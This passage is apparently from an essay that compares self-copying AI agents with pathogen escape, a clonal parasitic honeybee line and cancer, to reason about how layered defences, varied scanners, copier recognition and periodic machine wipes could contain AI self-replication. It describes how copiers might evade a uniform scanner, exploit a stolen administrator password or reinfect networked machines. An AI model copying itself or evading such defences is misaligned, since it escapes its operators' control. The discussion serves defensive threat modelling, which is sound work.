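Layers of defence help a great deal against random variation. Antia and colleagues found that if escape takes several changes that are useful only in combination, its probability is roughly proportional to µ raised to the number of changes. With two changes, each with a probability of one in 10,000, escape in the example would take about 12.5 million introductions instead of 5,000. *Building pyramids against the evolutionary emergence of pathogens* applies the same principle to viruses that attack bacteria, where a virus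 may need two independent mutations to get past the bacteria's immunity. The benefit is smaller if getting past one layer helps a copier to spread, and it may vanish if one stolen administrator password defeats both layers.

Using the same defence everywhere also risks helping any copier that can evade it. *The speed of vaccination rollout and the risk of pathogen adaptation* models a variant that can infect vaccinated people. The variant is likely to die out by chance when few people are vaccinated, but it becomes more likely to take hold as more people are vaccinated. Similarly, if every hosting company used the same scanner, a copier that could fool it could spread to all their machines without competition from other copiers.

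In 2003, monkeypox had an R0 in humans clearly below 1. Smallpox vaccine gives about 85 per cent protection against it, but vaccination had stopped, so Antia and colleagues warned of longer chains of infection and more chances for the virus to adapt. According to *Human outbreak detection and best practice MPXV analysis and interpretation with squirrel*, the virus has been spreading among people since at least 2016, and it caused a worldwide outbreak in 2022. People have also continued to catch it from animals. *Genomics reveals zoonotic and sustained human mpox spread in West Africa* traced 105 of 109 Nigerian samples to sustained human transmission and all nine from Cameroon to animals.

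The warning was right about the danger, but these findings don't confirm the mechanism. An enzyme in human cells causes the mutations that identify human transmission, so they don't show that the virus adapted. Falling immunity, or an introduction into a group of people with more close contacts, could have raised R above 1 without any escape variant. AI copiers could likewise spread more easily if owners stopped updating their machines.

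### The Cape honeybee clone

One line of honeybees has already defeated worker policing. In the Cape honeybee of southern South Africa, more than 99 per cent of workers' eggs become females instead of males (Wallberg, Pirk and colleagues, 2016, *Identification of Multiple Loci Associated with Social Parasitism in Honeybees*). A worker can therefore produce near-copies of herself without mating. Parasitic Cape workers also produce the chemical signals of a queen and live three to five months, compared with six weeks for other workers.

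Beekeepers moved Cape honeybee hives north, and since 1990 Cape workers have invaded colonies of a neighbouring subspecies, *Apis mellifera scutellata*. *Increased response to sequential infections of honeybee, Apis mellifera scutellata, colonies* (Neumann and Pirk, 2019) reports that all the parasitic workers there belong to one clone, descended from a single worker. The clone covered about 275,000 square kilometres, and the invasion was destroying thousands of colonies a year. An invaded colony loses its queen. The laying workers cannot lay as many eggs as a queen, so the colony dwindles and dies (Patterson Rosa, Eimanifar and colleagues, 2021, *Attack of the dark clones*).

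The host colonies do have some resistance. Neumann and Pirk put 50 newly emerged workers from the clone into each of four *scutellata* colonies, watched for ten days, and repeated the test with new workers 36 hours later. The clone's workers disappeared at an average of 19.7 per cent a day in the first round and 39.4 per cent in the second. Unrelated *scutellata* workers also disappeared, but more slowly, at 13.8 and then 21.3 per cent. The colonies removed most of the parasites before their ovaries had developed, which takes about six and a half days. The bees may have learned to recognise the intruders, and the clone's uniformity may have made that easier, a weakness that exact copies of an AI agent would share.

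This case is good evidence that one founder can be enough, and that policing that works against ordinary workers can fail against a variant. We can't infer from it how often one founder is enough, because nobody has counted the lines of Cape workers that died out. The clone hasn't eliminated its hosts, which still produce new colonies.

AI agents differ from the bees in two ways. The clone's workers kill the colonies that raise their young, so they constantly need new colonies, while an AI copier can run on a machine for years without damaging it. Resistance in bees also spreads slowly, as surviving colonies send out swarms. Agents that refuse to copy themselves don't spread resistance by reproducing, but a developer who finds a way to recognise a copier can add it to every agent within days.

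### Cancer within one body and beyond it

Animal bodies show how effective prevention and enforcement can be together. A human adult replaces around 330 billion cells a day, or about ten thousand trillion divisions in 80 years. Roughly one person in five develops cancer, which is about one cancer per 50,000 trillion divisions. That is far lower than the rate of one conversion per 18 trillion tasks that the norm would need if nobody resisted copiers.

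Bodies do this with layers of defence. Most cancers need several separate mutations, because a damaged cell may stop dividing or destroy itself, and immune cells kill some of the cells that do neither. But mutations accumulate, so the risk of most cancers rises steeply with age, and natural selection does little to improve defences that fail mainly after people have had their children.

A lineage of animals can survive with cancer defences that last only a lifetime, because a tumour normally dies with its host and each new body starts from a single fertilised egg. Operators could do something similar by wiping their machines every few months and reinstalling everything from clean files. Enforcement would then have to hold only from one wipe to the next, rather than for ever.

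Transmissible cancers are the exception, because their cells pass from one animal to another and outlive the animal in which they arose. Rainey describes examples in dogs, Tasmanian devils and marine bivalves such as clams, and points out that these tumours have become independent lineages that evolve by mutation and natural selection. Dogs pass their tumour on mainly through mating, and devils pass theirs on by biting each other's faces. The dog tumour began in one animal several thousand years ago.

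Cancer is a poor guide to how often refusers would turn into copiers. Body cells divide routinely, and each division can introduce a harmful mutation, whereas refusers don't copy themselves. Cells in one body also share nearly all their genes with its eggs or sperm, so evolution has favoured restraint in them, while an agent's restraint comes from its training.

AI copiers can spread between machines more easily than cancer spreads between animals. A tumour cell needs physical contact to reach another animal, whose immune system will usually reject it as foreign tissue. An AI copier can cross a network in minutes, and the next machine may run the same software. Wiping machines one at a time would do little good if copiers on the others could reinfect them. Operators would have to wipe all the connected machines together, or keep each clean one disconnected until the rest were done.
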